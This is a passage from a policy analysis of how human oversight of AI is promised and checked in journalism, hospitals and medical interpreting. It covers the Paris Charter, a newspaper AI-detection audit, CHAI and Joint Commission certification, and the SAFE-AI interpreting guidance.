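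The European Federation of Journalists signed the charter and secured a clause saying that AI companies should compensate rights holders for their content and that journalists should get a share. The federation's only regret was that the charter left out press councils and similar bodies, which hear complaints about journalism and publish rulings on them. Its general secretary, Ricardo Gutiérrez, wanted the charter to give these bodies an explicit role in judging whether the media use AI ethically.

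The charter called for a new outside check on AI tools, which publishers rejected, and didn't mention press councils, the outside check that many countries already had. Press councils would have been easier to involve because they have staff, procedures and some standing with editors. But they mostly depend on complaints, and readers who don't know that AI wrote an article have no reason to complain about it.

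### What American newspapers print

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, measured how often that happens. They started with 6,175 newspaper websites and kept the 1,528 that worked and had an active RSS feed, a machine-readable list of new articles. About twice a week between 15 June and 15 September 2025, their software read each feed and downloaded up to 50 recent articles per paper. The resulting 186,507 articles come mostly from local and regional papers, and the sample lacks print-only papers and most sites without a feed.

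The researchers ran each article through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram estimates how likely it is that AI wrote each segment of a text, then labels the whole article as human-written, mixed or AI-generated. It flagged 9.1% of the articles as either AI-generated (5.2%) or mixed (3.9%). The mixed label doesn't show whether AI tidied the prose or wrote half the story.

Detectors sometimes flag human writing, so the error rate matters. Pangram's maker puts it at about one in 100,000 for news text, but people from the company are among the paper's authors. Outside researchers found 0.08%. Russell and colleagues also ran the detector on 5,029 opinion articles that newspapers published before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT, and it flagged five, or 0.1%. Even at that rate, the number of false alarms in the main sample would be at most

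0.001 × 186,507 ≈ 187,

or about 1% of the 17,059 flagged articles.

A second detector, GPTZero, agreed less often. The researchers gave it 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 that it had labelled human-written. GPTZero called 78.4% of the first group AI and 2% of the second. If those rates held across the whole sample, GPTZero would have flagged

0.091 × 0.784 + 0.909 × 0.02 ≈ 0.09,

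or about 9% of articles, almost the same total as Pangram. This assumes that it would treat mixed articles, which the test left out, like AI-generated ones. The overall share therefore looks fairly solid, while the verdict on any single article is much less certain, and nobody should discipline a reporter on the strength of one flag.

The researchers checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, for any statement that AI had been involved. Seven of them (3.5%) had one. Some of the others may not have needed a statement under the charter's "significant impact" test, if AI only polished the style. But about 57% of all flagged articles were wholly AI-generated. If the sample had the same mix, it included about 115 such articles, and even if all seven disclosures were among them, 94% of the wholly AI-generated articles had no such statement.

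Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI. Twelve allowed AI under stated conditions and two prohibited it. Those two don't prove that papers ignore their own bans, because with a false alarm rate of 1% among flagged articles, about two of the 200 would be mistakes.

Outlets have a reason not to disclose their use of AI. Russell and colleagues cite experiments in which readers found an article less credible after learning that a machine wrote it. An outlet that stays silent usually avoids this loss of credibility, because few readers can recognise AI text unaided. This makes it less likely that trust alone will reward careful outlets.

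The audit couldn't show whether an editor had read the flagged articles, but the researchers checked the accuracy of 100 AI-generated and 100 human-written articles by hand. They found at least one invented or false claim, such as a fabricated quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of the AI-generated articles and five of the human-written ones. If editors did review those 41 articles, they missed the errors. Small papers use more AI and probably have fewer editors, so some of the difference in error rates may come from thin staffing rather than from AI.

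AI use also varied a great deal.

| Articles, June to September 2025 | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Papers with a print circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Papers with a smaller circulation | 9.3% |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages | 31.0% |
| News in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* | 0.7% |
| Opinion pieces in the same three papers | 4.6% |

The detector flagged 8.5% of articles at the average small paper but less than 3% at half of small papers, so a minority of heavy users accounts for much of the total. The rate also varied by owner. It was above 15% at the chains Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media and below 1% at Hearst. One instruction from a chain's head office could probably change more articles than persuading editors one at a time to follow a charter.

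Clause 4 is harder to apply to opinion pages, because an outlet answers for a guest's article but doesn't see how the guest wrote it. Most of the flagged opinion pieces came from occasional contributors such as politicians and executives, while regular columnists hardly ever used AI. Russell and colleagues suggest asking contributors to declare their AI use when they submit. AI text also reaches news stories through the people reporters quote. One article that the detector labelled human-written contained a quotation that looked AI-generated and had probably reached the reporter that way.

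Russell and colleagues compare newspapers by size, owner, state, language and topic, but not by any connection to the Paris Charter. Few if any of these newspapers had promised to follow the charter, so the audit describes the problem it addresses rather than the charter's results. The researchers have released links to the articles and plan to keep updating their data, so somebody could use the same detector to compare outlets that adopt the charter with similar ones that don't.

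### Newsroom rules and the editors who apply them

Written rules on human oversight are more common in British newsrooms than in public relations, where about 15% of survey respondents had them. The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* surveyed 1,004 journalists between August and November 2024. Of these, 44% said their main outlet had guidelines on human oversight and control, and 42% said it had guidelines on transparency. More than half (56%) used AI at work at least once a week, mostly for tasks such as transcription and translation, and one in ten used it at least monthly to write first drafts.

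The survey can't show whether the charter contributed to the 44%. Its fieldwork began nine months after the charter's launch, but it has no earlier figures for comparison and doesn't identify which outlets follow the charter. Publicly owned outlets and those in large groups were more likely to have guidelines, which suggests that resources played a part. Guidelines were less common in poorer countries. CNTI cites a survey from late 2024 in which about 80% of 221 journalists in the Global South said their newsroom had no AI policy.

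Existing policies are much like the charter. CNTI found that they emphasise transparency, human supervision and human verification, but that few turn these into concrete steps or include a clear way to oversee compliance. Some allow "appropriate" uses without defining the word. Claudia Báez, a member of the group behind the review, says Latin American journalists often use personal AI accounts without oversight, even where a formal policy exists. She cites the Colombian newspaper *El Espectador*, where AI-generated misinformation went unnoticed for months.

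Better-written rules might work. A study of journalists' tweets, cited by CNTI, found that they generally complied when newsrooms restricted what they could post on social media. CNTI expects them to follow AI policies too. But editors can see when a public post breaks the rules, whereas a reporter's use of a chatbot leaves little trace in the finished article.

Even clear rules work only if staff have time to apply them. Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders and experts from 13 countries for the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, published in 2026. Almost all regarded human oversight as their main safeguard, and several said it was under strain. Annika Ruoranen, formerly responsible for AI governance at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, said the work fell on middle managers who were already "super packed". At Scroll, an Indian news site, staff grew so tired from reviewing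 AI-assisted text that managers limited how much each person is expected to check.

Scroll's limit is a sensible change to working routines because it protects the capacity to oversee AI, not just the authority to do so. Factchequeado, which serves Spanish speakers in the United States, has done something close to what clause 3 describes. It negotiated regular automated tests with its chatbot supplier and runs its own evaluation every fortnight. This testing isn't independent, but it answers Ramos's objection about speed, because repeated tests can keep up with a changing tool. Neither Scroll nor Factchequeado credited the charter in Sharma's account.

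Efficiency is still the most common measure of AI's success in newsrooms, according to a survey of 448 newsrooms by WAN-IFRA and the consultancy FT Strategies, which Sharma also cites. In the survey, 42% reported saving time. A manager who has promised savings will find it hard to give editors more time for each article.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required organisations to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The charter calls for both human control and disclosure, so a publisher that uses this exemption to skip disclosure obeys the law but falls short of clause 5.

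The exception gives outlets a reason to pay for editors, which may do readers more good than a label, but also a reason to count a quick skim as a review. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who oversees responsible AI at Czech Television and worked on the EU's code of practice for labelling AI content, doubts that the exception will work well. She told Sharma how easy it is "not to open the citation snippets", the links that let a journalist check an AI system's sources.

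### Where the charter has been used

Les Surligneurs, a small non-profit association, incorporated the charter into its own rules in 2025. Its code keeps clause 3, which requires the independent evaluation that the publishers' federation had called unrealistic. In the code, the association also promises a public register of AI systems. Unlike the charter, the code requires compliance with the whole text within six months of adoption and provides for a review on each anniversary if one is needed. Readers can therefore check after six months whether the register exists. The evaluation clause will be harder to meet, because the association still has to find someone to do the evaluation.

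Tunisia's press council has done part of what the European Federation of Journalists wanted. The Conseil de Presse's *Charte Nationale du déploiement de l’intelligence artificielle dans le Journalisme* (2026) cites the Paris Charter and European data protection law among its sources. It makes the council the mediator between the public and the media in disputes over AI. It also sorts uses of AI into permitted, tolerated and forbidden, forbids publishing AI-generated text without any human supervision, and provides model labels for outlets to print. A complainant can use these provisions more easily than a general statement about human agency.

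The council may also create a badge for outlets that sign. Its proposed wording assures readers that a human verifies every piece of AI-assisted content. But the council hasn't said how it would check this before awarding the badge, or when it would withdraw it. Mediation may settle a dispute, but it carries no penalty.

AFP, whose news director sat on the commission, has a stricter rule than the charter. In a November 2026 interview, AFP's chairman, Fabrice Fries, said that AI may assist the agency's journalism but that "we cannot generate content with AI" (Chen, 2026, *Human judgment must guide AI use in journalism, says AFP chairman*). Outsiders could roughly check whether AFP follows this rule by running a few thousand of its stories through an AI detector. The rule is weak evidence of the charter's influence, because Fries didn't mention the charter and a news agency has its own reasons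 to guard its reputation for accuracy.

RSF itself has turned to governments. After the Paris AI Action Summit in 2025, it welcomed the mention of information integrity in a declaration with 62 signatories but warned that the text lacked concrete measures, according to the Press Council of South Africa's *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*. Much the same criticism applies to the Paris Charter. RSF has built a scheme with checks before. In 2021 it launched the Journalism Trust Initiative, an international certification for news organisations, which is mentioned in Adweknow's *Signing of the new Charter on Editorial Independence and Professional Ethics*. A similar certifier could confirm every year that an outlet keeps the public record of AI systems and has named the people responsible for them.

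Publishers have joined a different campaign. WAN-IFRA's *Media outlets worldwide join call for AI companies to help protect news* (2025) reports that thousands of outlets backed five principles that WAN-IFRA drew up with the European Broadcasting Union. The principles are all addressed to AI developers, which makes them much easier for publishers to sign than a text that binds publishers themselves. CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (July 2026) says that news organisations "are left to decide on their own rules" for using AI, more than two and a half years after the charter's launch.

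## Hospitals: the Coalition for Health AI

American hospitals already had an outside inspector, the Joint Commission, when they began making promises about AI. The commission, a non-profit that dates from 1951, evaluates more than 23,000 healthcare organisations and programmes, and hospitals need accreditation before they can bill insurers. Since June 2026 it has also offered a voluntary certificate for the responsible use of AI. The certificate draws on step-by-step guides from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit whose members include hospitals and technology companies. Neither the Venice Pledge nor the Paris Charter has led to inspections of this kind.

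### The pledge of December 2023

In December 2023, 28 healthcare providers and insurers announced voluntary commitments on AI, which the Biden White House publicised. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) led and organised the initiative, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's briefing *Healthcare Providers and AI Companies Commit to Safe AI Use*. The signatories included the hospital group Mass General Brigham and the insurer Premera Blue Cross. The group later grew to nearly 40, according to Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles health system that joined it.

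Brainard, Tanden and Prabhakar (2023), three senior officials in the Biden White House, listed the organisations' promises. They would use AI to achieve fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe results. They would follow a risk management framework for applications built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots, and would monitor and address any harm. They would also develop valuable uses of AI, such as reducing clinician burnout, and inform users whenever content was "largely AI-generated and not reviewed or edited by people".

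Only this last promise mentions human review, and it doesn't require it. A hospital can send patients AI-written messages that nobody has read, as long as it tells them. The promise doesn't define review, so the hospital can avoid telling them by having a nurse glance at each message first. The European Union's AI Act gives publishers a similar choice between reviewing a text and labelling it.

Brainard and colleagues warned that clinical AI tools without human oversight can make dangerous errors. But they mentioned no deadline, penalty or check on the signatories.

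The signatories were also keen to promote AI, and a hospital could keep a good part of the pledge by buying more AI tools. Their commitment document called AI "a once-in-a-generation opportunity" to improve healthcare, as VentureBeat reported, and a co-founder of the insurer Oscar Health used the same phrase in a statement to Fierce Healthcare.

At least one signatory said it was already doing what it had pledged. Duke Health quoted Mary Klotman, who oversees health affairs at Duke University, as saying that the pledge "reflects many years of work" there. Michael Pencina, Duke Health's chief data scientist, added, "We are not catching up on this." If most signatories were like Duke, much of any lead they had over other hospitals would be explained by which hospitals chose to sign.

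### The coalition and its plan for testing laboratories

Duke was also a founding member of CHAI, which clinicians started. CHAI had about 3,000 members when it agreed to work with the Joint Commission in June 2025, and it reported "more than 3,000" a year later. Its members include health systems, patient groups, universities, start-ups and large established companies. CHAI did not name its funders in its announcements of the guidance and the playbooks, so readers of those announcements can't tell how much of its money comes from companies that sell AI.

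Some of its early products help hospitals question those companies. According to the trade publication Healthcare Dive, the products include a template for a "model card", which sets out an AI model's intended use and possible risks, and a registry where healthcare organisations can look up the cards. A hospital can read a tool's card before signing a contract, although developers fill in the cards themselves.

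CHAI had a more ambitious plan for outside testing, a network of private "assurance laboratories" that would vet algorithms so that hospitals could rely on the results. In *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, a January 2026 commentary in the medical journal *JAMA*, Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen see the appeal of doing much of this work once rather than at every hospital. They point out that hospitals don't assess every new doctor's competence from scratch, because state agencies license doctors. No such agency exists for AI.

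An invented example shows how much work a laboratory could save. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals buy the same tool for predicting sepsis, and that a full evaluation takes 300 hours. If each hospital does its own, they spend 300,000 hours between them. If one laboratory does the full evaluation and each hospital spends 30 hours checking the tool on its own patients, the total is

300 + 1,000 × 30 = 30,300 hours,

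or about a tenth as much. The local check is still necessary, because a tool that works well on the laboratory's data may do badly on a hospital's older or sicker patients.

The Biden administration supported the approach, but the Trump administration opposes it. Palmieri and colleagues summarise the concern that a private coalition with heavy industry membership could entrench the dominant vendors and act as a regulator without being one. They cite an October 2025 Politico report with the word "cartel" in its headline.

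The concern is reasonable, because a company that helps design a test can steer it towards whatever its own product does well, and a start-up may struggle to pay for testing at all. CHAI usually answers that its membership is open to everyone and that it works by consensus. These policies only partly address the concern, since a large vendor can pay people to attend every working group, while a rural hospital may have one person for all its technology. Still, the federal government has not provided a comprehensive way of assessing these tools, so most of the testing falls to individual hospitals.

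### Seven elements of guidance

On 11 June 2025 the Joint Commission and CHAI announced that they would write guidance and playbooks together, followed by a certification programme. The Joint Commission (2025) said the partnership would be the first to issue AI guidance for more than 80% of American healthcare organisations and programmes. That figure is an estimate of how many would receive the guidance, and receiving it does not oblige them to act on it.

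The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* on 17 September 2025. The guidance has seven elements, written mostly as things that hospitals "should" do. CHAI intended hospitals to interpret it flexibly (CHAI, 2025), and Jonathan Perlin, the Joint Commission's president, described it as guidance for organisations "to self-govern with AI".

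| Element | What a hospital should do | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and governance | Set up a formal structure to oversee AI, appoint someone with technical expertise to lead it, and keep the board informed | Who sits on the team; expertise in AI itself is only "ideally" needed |
| Privacy and transparency | Protect patient data; tell patients when AI directly affects their care | When telling them is "appropriate" and consent "relevant" |
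| Data security | Encrypt data, control and audit access, and prepare for breaches | Which limits to write into data contracts |
| Quality monitoring | Ask vendors how they tested a tool, then keep checking it locally | How often to check, depending on the risk |
| Safety reporting | Report AI-related incidents in confidence to an independent body | Whether to report, since this is voluntary |
| Risk and bias | Find out whether the developer tested for bias, and test on local data | How far to go, since some steps apply only "when possible" |
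| Training | Teach staff about each tool they use and its limits | Which tools need regular retraining |

The guidance is firmest on data security, because federal privacy law already covers most of it and a breach can bring a penalty. An auditor could also check encryption quickly. It is much harder to define what hospitals should tell patients about AI. Palmieri and colleagues note that doctors don't usually ask for consent to each device they use, such as one scalpel rather than another, and ask whether every radiology report now needs a disclaimer. The guidance leaves that decision to each hospital, so two hospitals could use the same scan-reading software, tell patients different things, and both comply.

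The reporting element would help hospitals learn from each other. If an update makes an AI tool miss strokes at one hospital, an independent body that collects reports could spot the same fault at five others and warn the rest. Taylor (2026) reports in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* that ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, has opened its network to such reports. Keeping reports confidential encourages hospitals to submit them, but it also means that patients can't find out which hospital had the fault.

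### Where clinicians' judgement comes in

None of the seven elements requires a clinician to review what an AI tool produces. In the background section, the Joint Commission and CHAI warn that overreliance on AI could diminish the role of human judgement, and say that people and tools should "complement each other". They also cite the importance of "keeping humans in the decision-making process" as a reason for reporting safety incidents, though a hospital could report every error made by a fully automatic tool without involving anyone in its decisions.

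The playbooks, which CHAI published on 27 May 2026, give more detail and cover eight areas, from AI policy to contracts with outside suppliers. More than 150 people took part in the workshops and working groups behind them, according to CHAI (2026). CHAI's slides for community clinics, *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), list "clinician override" among the subjects of the playbook on managing AI tools from approval to retirement. An override lets a clinician reject the tool's recommendation, which gives clinicians authority that the September guidance doesn't.

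The slides also explain a tool for rating risk, in which human review is one of eleven factors affecting patient safety.

| Who checks the AI's output before anyone acts on it | Risk rating for this factor |
|---|---|
| A relevant expert always reviews it | Low |
| Review by an expert is optional | Medium |
| No provider ever reviews it | High |

This is a sensible way to compare tools, and it makes hospitals ask whether anyone checks the output. But a high rating doesn't prohibit unreviewed use. The hospital decides how much risk to accept, and the other factors, such as how vulnerable the patients are and how quickly staff could correct a mistake, might all be rated low risk.

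The rating also depends on whether a review happens, regardless of how good it is. An AI tool that drafts messages to patients gets the low rating if a doctor must approve every message, even if the doctor approves 80 between appointments and spends four seconds on each. Making approval optional would raise the rating to medium, although a doctor who carefully read only the ten most worrying drafts might catch more errors. A better rating would account for how long reviewers have and how often they change something.

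Even deciding what counts as review "before any action" can be difficult. In one of CHAI's examples, a chatbot books outpatient appointments and a person then confirms each one. That review comes before the action if the action is the patient's visit, but after it if the action is the booking.

Clinicians' review matters more because federal regulators rely on it. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, has chosen to focus its enforcement on automated AI with no physician in the loop, according to Palmieri and colleagues. A tool that only advises a doctor therefore gets less federal attention, because regulators assume the doctor will catch its mistakes. If the hospital gives the doctor no time to check the tool's advice, the patient may be protected by neither the doctor's review nor federal enforcement.

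Christopher Lee, a UCLA Health nurse who worked on the playbooks, said in CHAI's *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026) that one concrete result of nurses taking part was "making sure nurses were explicitly named" among those who should sit on governance bodies. He also wanted "meaningful human oversight" and warned against using the time AI saves to increase workloads. Heavier workloads would leave nurses less time to question an AI tool, even if they had the authority to do so.

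### What a hospital must show to earn the certificate

The Joint Commission launched the certificate on 1 June 2026, five days after the playbooks came out. Organisations pay a fee based on their type and size, and they don't need Joint Commission accreditation. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that the certificate covers governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and a combined area of transparency, education and training.

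Two of the Joint Commission's leaders, Ken Grubbs and William Walders, explained the requirements in Healthcare Dive's *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?* (2026), and Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) gives further examples. Taken together, they suggest that a hospital should expect to show:

- a governance structure for AI, in whatever form suits the hospital
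- written policies on permitted and prohibited uses
- a register of its AI products, with a record of changes to them
- protection of patient data from unauthorised access
- a way to find and reduce risks such as bias
- continuing checks on quality and safety
- training for each role and use, and information for patients

The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI and doesn't validate any individual tool. Patients can reasonably conclude from it that the hospital has a process for finding bad tools, but a certified hospital with a diligent committee could still be using a poor sepsis predictor that the committee hasn't caught yet.

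Hospitals also decide which AI tools go through governance. Walders said people had asked whether this included the AI in their laundry's washing machines. He told them, "It's up to you," but said he would leave out the washing machine and probably include a CT scanner. Plenty of software is harder to classify. A program that decides which patients get the earliest appointments looks administrative, but it could delay someone's cancer diagnosis.

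The Joint Commission deliberately kept the rules loose. It considered prescribing who should sit on a hospital's governance body, but dropped the idea because in a small hospital, as Walders put it, the chief operating officer may also be the person "fixing the boiler". The loose rules make the certificate easier to earn for a clinic in rural Oklahoma, his example, but they also mean that a hospital group with a dozen specialists and a clinic with one overworked manager could hold the same certificate.

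### The first certified hospitals

In July 2026 Hackensack Meridian Health, one of NewJersey's largest health systems, with 18 hospitals, became the first organisation to earn the certificate. Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, said in August that many of the coalition's health systems were preparing to apply. None of them appears to have announced earning one by early December.

Joel Klein, Hackensack Meridian's chief digital and information officer, described the inspection in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The assessor chose an AI tool from the health system's inventory and asked for everything connected with it, including the supplier's contract, the data used to evaluate it, the steps taken to introduce it and its risk rating. Then the assessor questioned the people who use it. Joint Commission inspectors call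 this method a "tracer" and also use it in other hospital inspections.

This is the most thorough check on AI governance in the cases so far. The assessor chose the tool, so the hospital couldn't prepare just one for inspection, and talking to staff can reveal that a policy isn't followed in practice. Klein said the questions included whether staff know the tool exists and whether they follow it "slavishly", a sign of automation bias.

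The method also has weaknesses. An assessor who picks tools from the hospital's own inventory will miss any that the hospital left off, such as a chatbot that doctors use on their phones. Comparing the inventory with purchasing records and network traffic would find some of these. Staff who know they are talking to an inspector also have a reason to exaggerate how careful they are. An assessor could check their behavior by counting how often they acted on a tool's incorrect alerts over a month, much as researchers do in trials of doctors working with AI.

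One emergency nurse told the assessor that the tool's output is another data point to consider, like a patient's white blood cell count. Klein liked this answer, which is much better than blind trust, but it may mislead because many prediction tools use laboratory results. If this tool already uses the white cell count, a nurse who adds its warning to a high count is counting some of the evidence twice. Staff can avoid this only if their training covers each tool's inputs.

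The inspection mostly confirmed existing good practice. The certification process took three weeks, but the health system had already used its governance framework for four years, according to its chief medical informatics officer, Lauren Koniaris, in Healthcare Dive. The framework therefore dates from about 2022, before the certificate, the Joint Commission's guidance and the White House pledge, which Hackensack Meridian also signed. Certification may still change practice at hospitals that have to build something to pass, and the Joint Commission could show this by publishing what each applicant had to fix.

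Hackensack Meridian Health's announcement (2026) opens with a list of key points labeled "AI generated". This small disclosure fits the 2023 pledge, although the label doesn't show whether a person checked the list. According to one of the points, patients can ask their care team to explain how AI may support their care. That leaves it to patients to ask, and they may not know there is anything to ask about.

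### How many hospitals test their tools

A hospital that buys an AI tool can rely on the vendor's figures or test the tool on its own patients. Palmieri and colleagues cite a study by Nong and colleagues in the journal *Health Affairs*, which found that 61% of American hospitals that used AI had tested it locally for accuracy and 44% had tested it locally for bias. At least 17% (61 minus 44) had therefore tested for accuracy but not for bias, even though they evidently had the data and staff for some testing.

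A tool can be accurate overall and still fail one group badly. In an invented hospital, 900 of 1,000 patients speak English and 100 don't. A tool that gets 95% of the English speakers right and 60% of the others has an overall accuracy of

(0.95 × 900 + 0.60 × 100) / 1,000 = 91.5%,

which might satisfy a committee that looked only at the total. It would miss that the tool is wrong for two in five patients who don't speak English.

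Nong and colleagues published their results in January 2025, before the Joint Commission and CHAI had issued anything together, so their figures can serve as a baseline. More recent figures mostly cover how many people use AI and how many know the rules. An American Medical Association survey cited by Healthcare Dive found that more than 80% of physicians were using AI professionally in March 2026, over twice the share in 2023. But a report by the information company Wolters Kluwer found that only 27% of clinicians knew how their organisation was handling AI governance. A rule about reviewing AI output can do little to guide the other 73% unless it is built into the software.

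Figures for organisations are less reliable. The Joint Commission cited 2024 research in which 46% of healthcare organisations were in the early stages of introducing generative AI. In slides from July 2026, CHAI said that 72% of health systems were using or piloting AI tools and that under 30% had formal governance frameworks. If both figures are right, more than 42% of health systems use or pilot AI without a formal framework. But CHAI gave no source for either figure, and it was using them to persuade clinics that they needed its help.

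None of these later figures shows whether local testing has become more common. Hospitals' use of AI has grown so quickly that they would need to test far more tools than before just to stay at 61% and 44%. To measure the certificate's effect, researchers could repeat the Nong survey and compare hospitals that prepared for certification with similar ones that didn't.

### Small hospitals and their lawyers

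Palmieri and colleagues point out that nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and many of these are rural and short of money. To follow the guidance, a hospital must find an executive who understands AI, assemble a committee from several departments, and monitor each tool for errors and bias for as long as it is in use. A large teaching hospital can do this, but a small one is more likely to buy a finished product and trust the vendor, and may not have the means for an independent bias audit.

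CHAI replies that it designed the playbooks for organisations of every size. It offers free worksheets, sample policies and contract clauses from two large health systems, Mercy and Kaiser Permanente, and it suggests that clinics share services with their peers. Sharing is probably the most useful of these. Ten rural hospitals that use the same tool could pay one analyst to test it on their combined patients, which would also provide enough cases to detect bias in small groups. The contract clauses may help less, because a vendor that accepted Kaiser's terms can refuse them to a clinic with six doctors. CHAI itself lists "limited negotiating power" among community clinics' problems.

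The guidance is voluntary but could acquire some legal force. American courts judge doctors and hospitals by a standard of reasonable care, and guidance from reputable organisations helps define what is reasonable. Palmieri and colleagues expect that a doctor sued over an AI error could use the document to argue that checking the tool was the hospital's job. A hospital that couldn't afford the checks would then be in a difficult position, though courts may consider its resources.

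This would be a stronger incentive than any the 2023 pledge offered, but it could also weaken human oversight. If responsibility moves from doctors to hospitals, doctors have less legal reason to question the tool's output. The hospital's committee does have a reason to question it, but does not see the patient.

Accreditation would be an even stronger incentive. At the time Palmieri and colleagues wrote, the Joint Commission had not added the AI guidance to its accreditation requirements, and the certificate remains separate and voluntary. A hospital that never applies can keep using AI and billing insurers as before. Requiring even one measure for accreditation, such as a complete register of AI tools, would reach hospitals that have no interest in a certificate. Many small hospitals would have to meet that requirement to stay open, so the Joint Commission would need to replace its loosely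 worded recommendation with a much more precise rule.

Other organisations have begun offering their own checks. URAC, another accreditor, runs an AI programme that Gaikwad (2026), in *Under the Microscope*, calls the first AI accreditation in healthcare. The American College of Radiology launched an AI accreditation programme for radiology facilities in December 2026, according to Jeffries (2026), in *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*. It will examine how facilities govern, introduce and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027. A specialist body should be able to ask harder questions about scan-reading software than a general inspector can. But hospitals can also choose the accreditor that asks the easiest questions, and patients are unlikely to know how the accreditations differ.

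## Interpreting: the SAFE AI Task Force

*Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting* (Lopez Vera, 2026) uses a hypothetical case to show how a small mistranslation can change a medical decision without anyone noticing. A patient who speaks little English describes an occasional tightness in her chest to her doctor with an idiom from her own language. A professional interpreter would have asked her what she meant, but a translation system renders the idiom literally, as "discomfort" rather than "pressure", and the doctor decides that further tests can wait.

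A newspaper editor can read an AI draft before publishing it, but a doctor and patient who don't share a language can't check an AI system that interprets between them. The system sounds just as confident when it is wrong. Checking it takes a third person who knows both languages, usually an interpreter, and the hospital may have bought the system to avoid paying for one.

The Interpreting SAFE-AI Task Force, a voluntary coalition, has published advice since 2023 on when a machine may interpret. SAFE-AI stands for Stakeholders Advocating for Fair and Ethical AI.

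### Interpreters, vendors and Deaf advocates

The Interpreting SAFE-AI Task Force (2023) named 11 founders when it announced its plans on 16 June 2023. They included officers of a national council on healthcare interpreting, of a body that certifies healthcare interpreters, and of the North American branch of the International Federation of Translators. Two worked for MasterWord, which sells interpreting services, and one for Boostlingo, which makes software for remote interpreting. Another was an analyst at CSA Research, which studies the language industry.

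More than 350 people attended the online launch on 27 June, according to the Interpreting SAFE-AI Task Force's *SAFE-AI Task Force Organizes to Address AI in Interpreting* (2023). Natalya Mytareva, who runs the certifying body, said AI interpreting showed no sign of the privacy protection and professional ethics that healthcare requires. Ludmila Golovine, MasterWord's chief executive, said clients were already asking about AI interpreting, especially because it was "free". A 45-member assembly, including hospital staff, first met in September.

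In September 2023 the Interpreting SAFE-AI Task Force (2023) said it would put users' needs above "commercial or employment-centered considerations", but most of its founders earned their living from interpreting in some way. If machines replace interpreters, interpreters lose work and software vendors gain sales. A company that supplies interpreters and sells AI does best if customers want both. The founders also knew far more about how interpreting fails than a panel of outsiders would have.

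Deaf people also worried that developers would consult them too late. In 3Play Media's *Advocating for DeafSafeAI Regulations* (2024), one advocate explained why they wanted to be involved from the beginning: "We've learned our lesson." The task force brought in a sign language advisory group led by the Registry of Interpreters for the Deaf and the Conference of Interpreter Trainers. The group later became an independent partner, the Coalition for Sign Language Equity in Technology (CoSET), with members from Deaf organisations and universities. In *Presentation to the Language Access Advisory Board*, Shaul (2024) explains that CoSET stopped using the term "end users" because it makes Deaf people sound like the last step in the design.

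The advisory group held webinars with Deaf participants and sorted their comments by topic. When participants discussed what they wanted from AI interpreting, 60.5% of what they said concerned control by the language community's own representatives, and 24.9% concerned individual choice. Letting each patient refuse AI would therefore meet only part of their demand, because they also wanted bodies such as the National Association of the Deaf to have a say before a hospital buys an AI interpreting system.

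### The guidance of June 2024

The task force published its ethical guidance on 26 June 2024. It announced five principles but listed them differently when it addressed Colorado officials that October. CoSET gave a third version at the same meeting. The table pairs the closest matches.

| Announcement, July 2024 | Task force's slides, October 2024 | CoSET's slides, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| End-user autonomy | Accountability to end-users | End-user autonomy |
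| Safety and wellbeing | Safety and wellbeing | Safety and wellbeing |
| Transparent operations | Transparency about quality and implementation | Transparency about AI quality |
| Human oversight | Accountability | Companies' accountability for errors and harms |
| Privacy and security | AI as part of existing interpreting ecosystems | None |

Autonomy is the easiest principle to check. Katharine Allen, a founder who works for Boostlingo, said in Localization Today's *Inside the AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit* (2026) that people should know when AI is interpreting and be able to switch to a human at any time. An inspector could test this by phoning a clinic, asking for a human interpreter and timing the wait.

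The safety principle allows AI to widen access as long as it doesn't make too many errors for the task at hand. Applying it requires measuring those errors, so it depends on transparency. Molly Glass of CoSET wants platforms to collect their error rates and report them to everyone who uses the service. A hospital that received a separate rate for each language could stop using the tool for the languages with the highest rates.

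Both October lists have accountability instead of human oversight, the fourth principle in the announcement. Either can exist without the other. A hospital could have an interpreter listen to every AI call without anyone being responsible for compensating a patient harmed by a mistake, or a vendor could accept full liability for calls that no human monitors.

Privacy matters because many commercial systems send patients' words to outside servers, as Lopez Vera points out. The last principle on the task force's October list, about existing ecosystems, seems to mean that AI should work alongside interpreters and the services that supply them. This would certainly protect interpreting companies and could also protect patients.

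*First-of-Its-Kind Ethical AI Guidance* (2024), in which the Interpreting SAFE-AI Task Force announced its principles, mentions no signatories, inspections or penalties. A vendor can say it follows the guidance without anyone checking, whereas a hospital that wants the Joint Commission's AI certificate has to let an assessor question its staff.

### Sorting conversations, step by step

The October slides, the Interpreting SAFE-AI Task Force's *Interpreting with Integrity* (2024), turn the advice into a procedure:

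1. Decide whether the encounter is low risk. If it isn't, use a human interpreter.
2. If it is low risk and the content is simple, use AI.
3. If it is low risk but the content is complex, ask whether the AI can handle it. If so, use AI with human oversight.
4. If the AI can't handle it, use a human interpreter.

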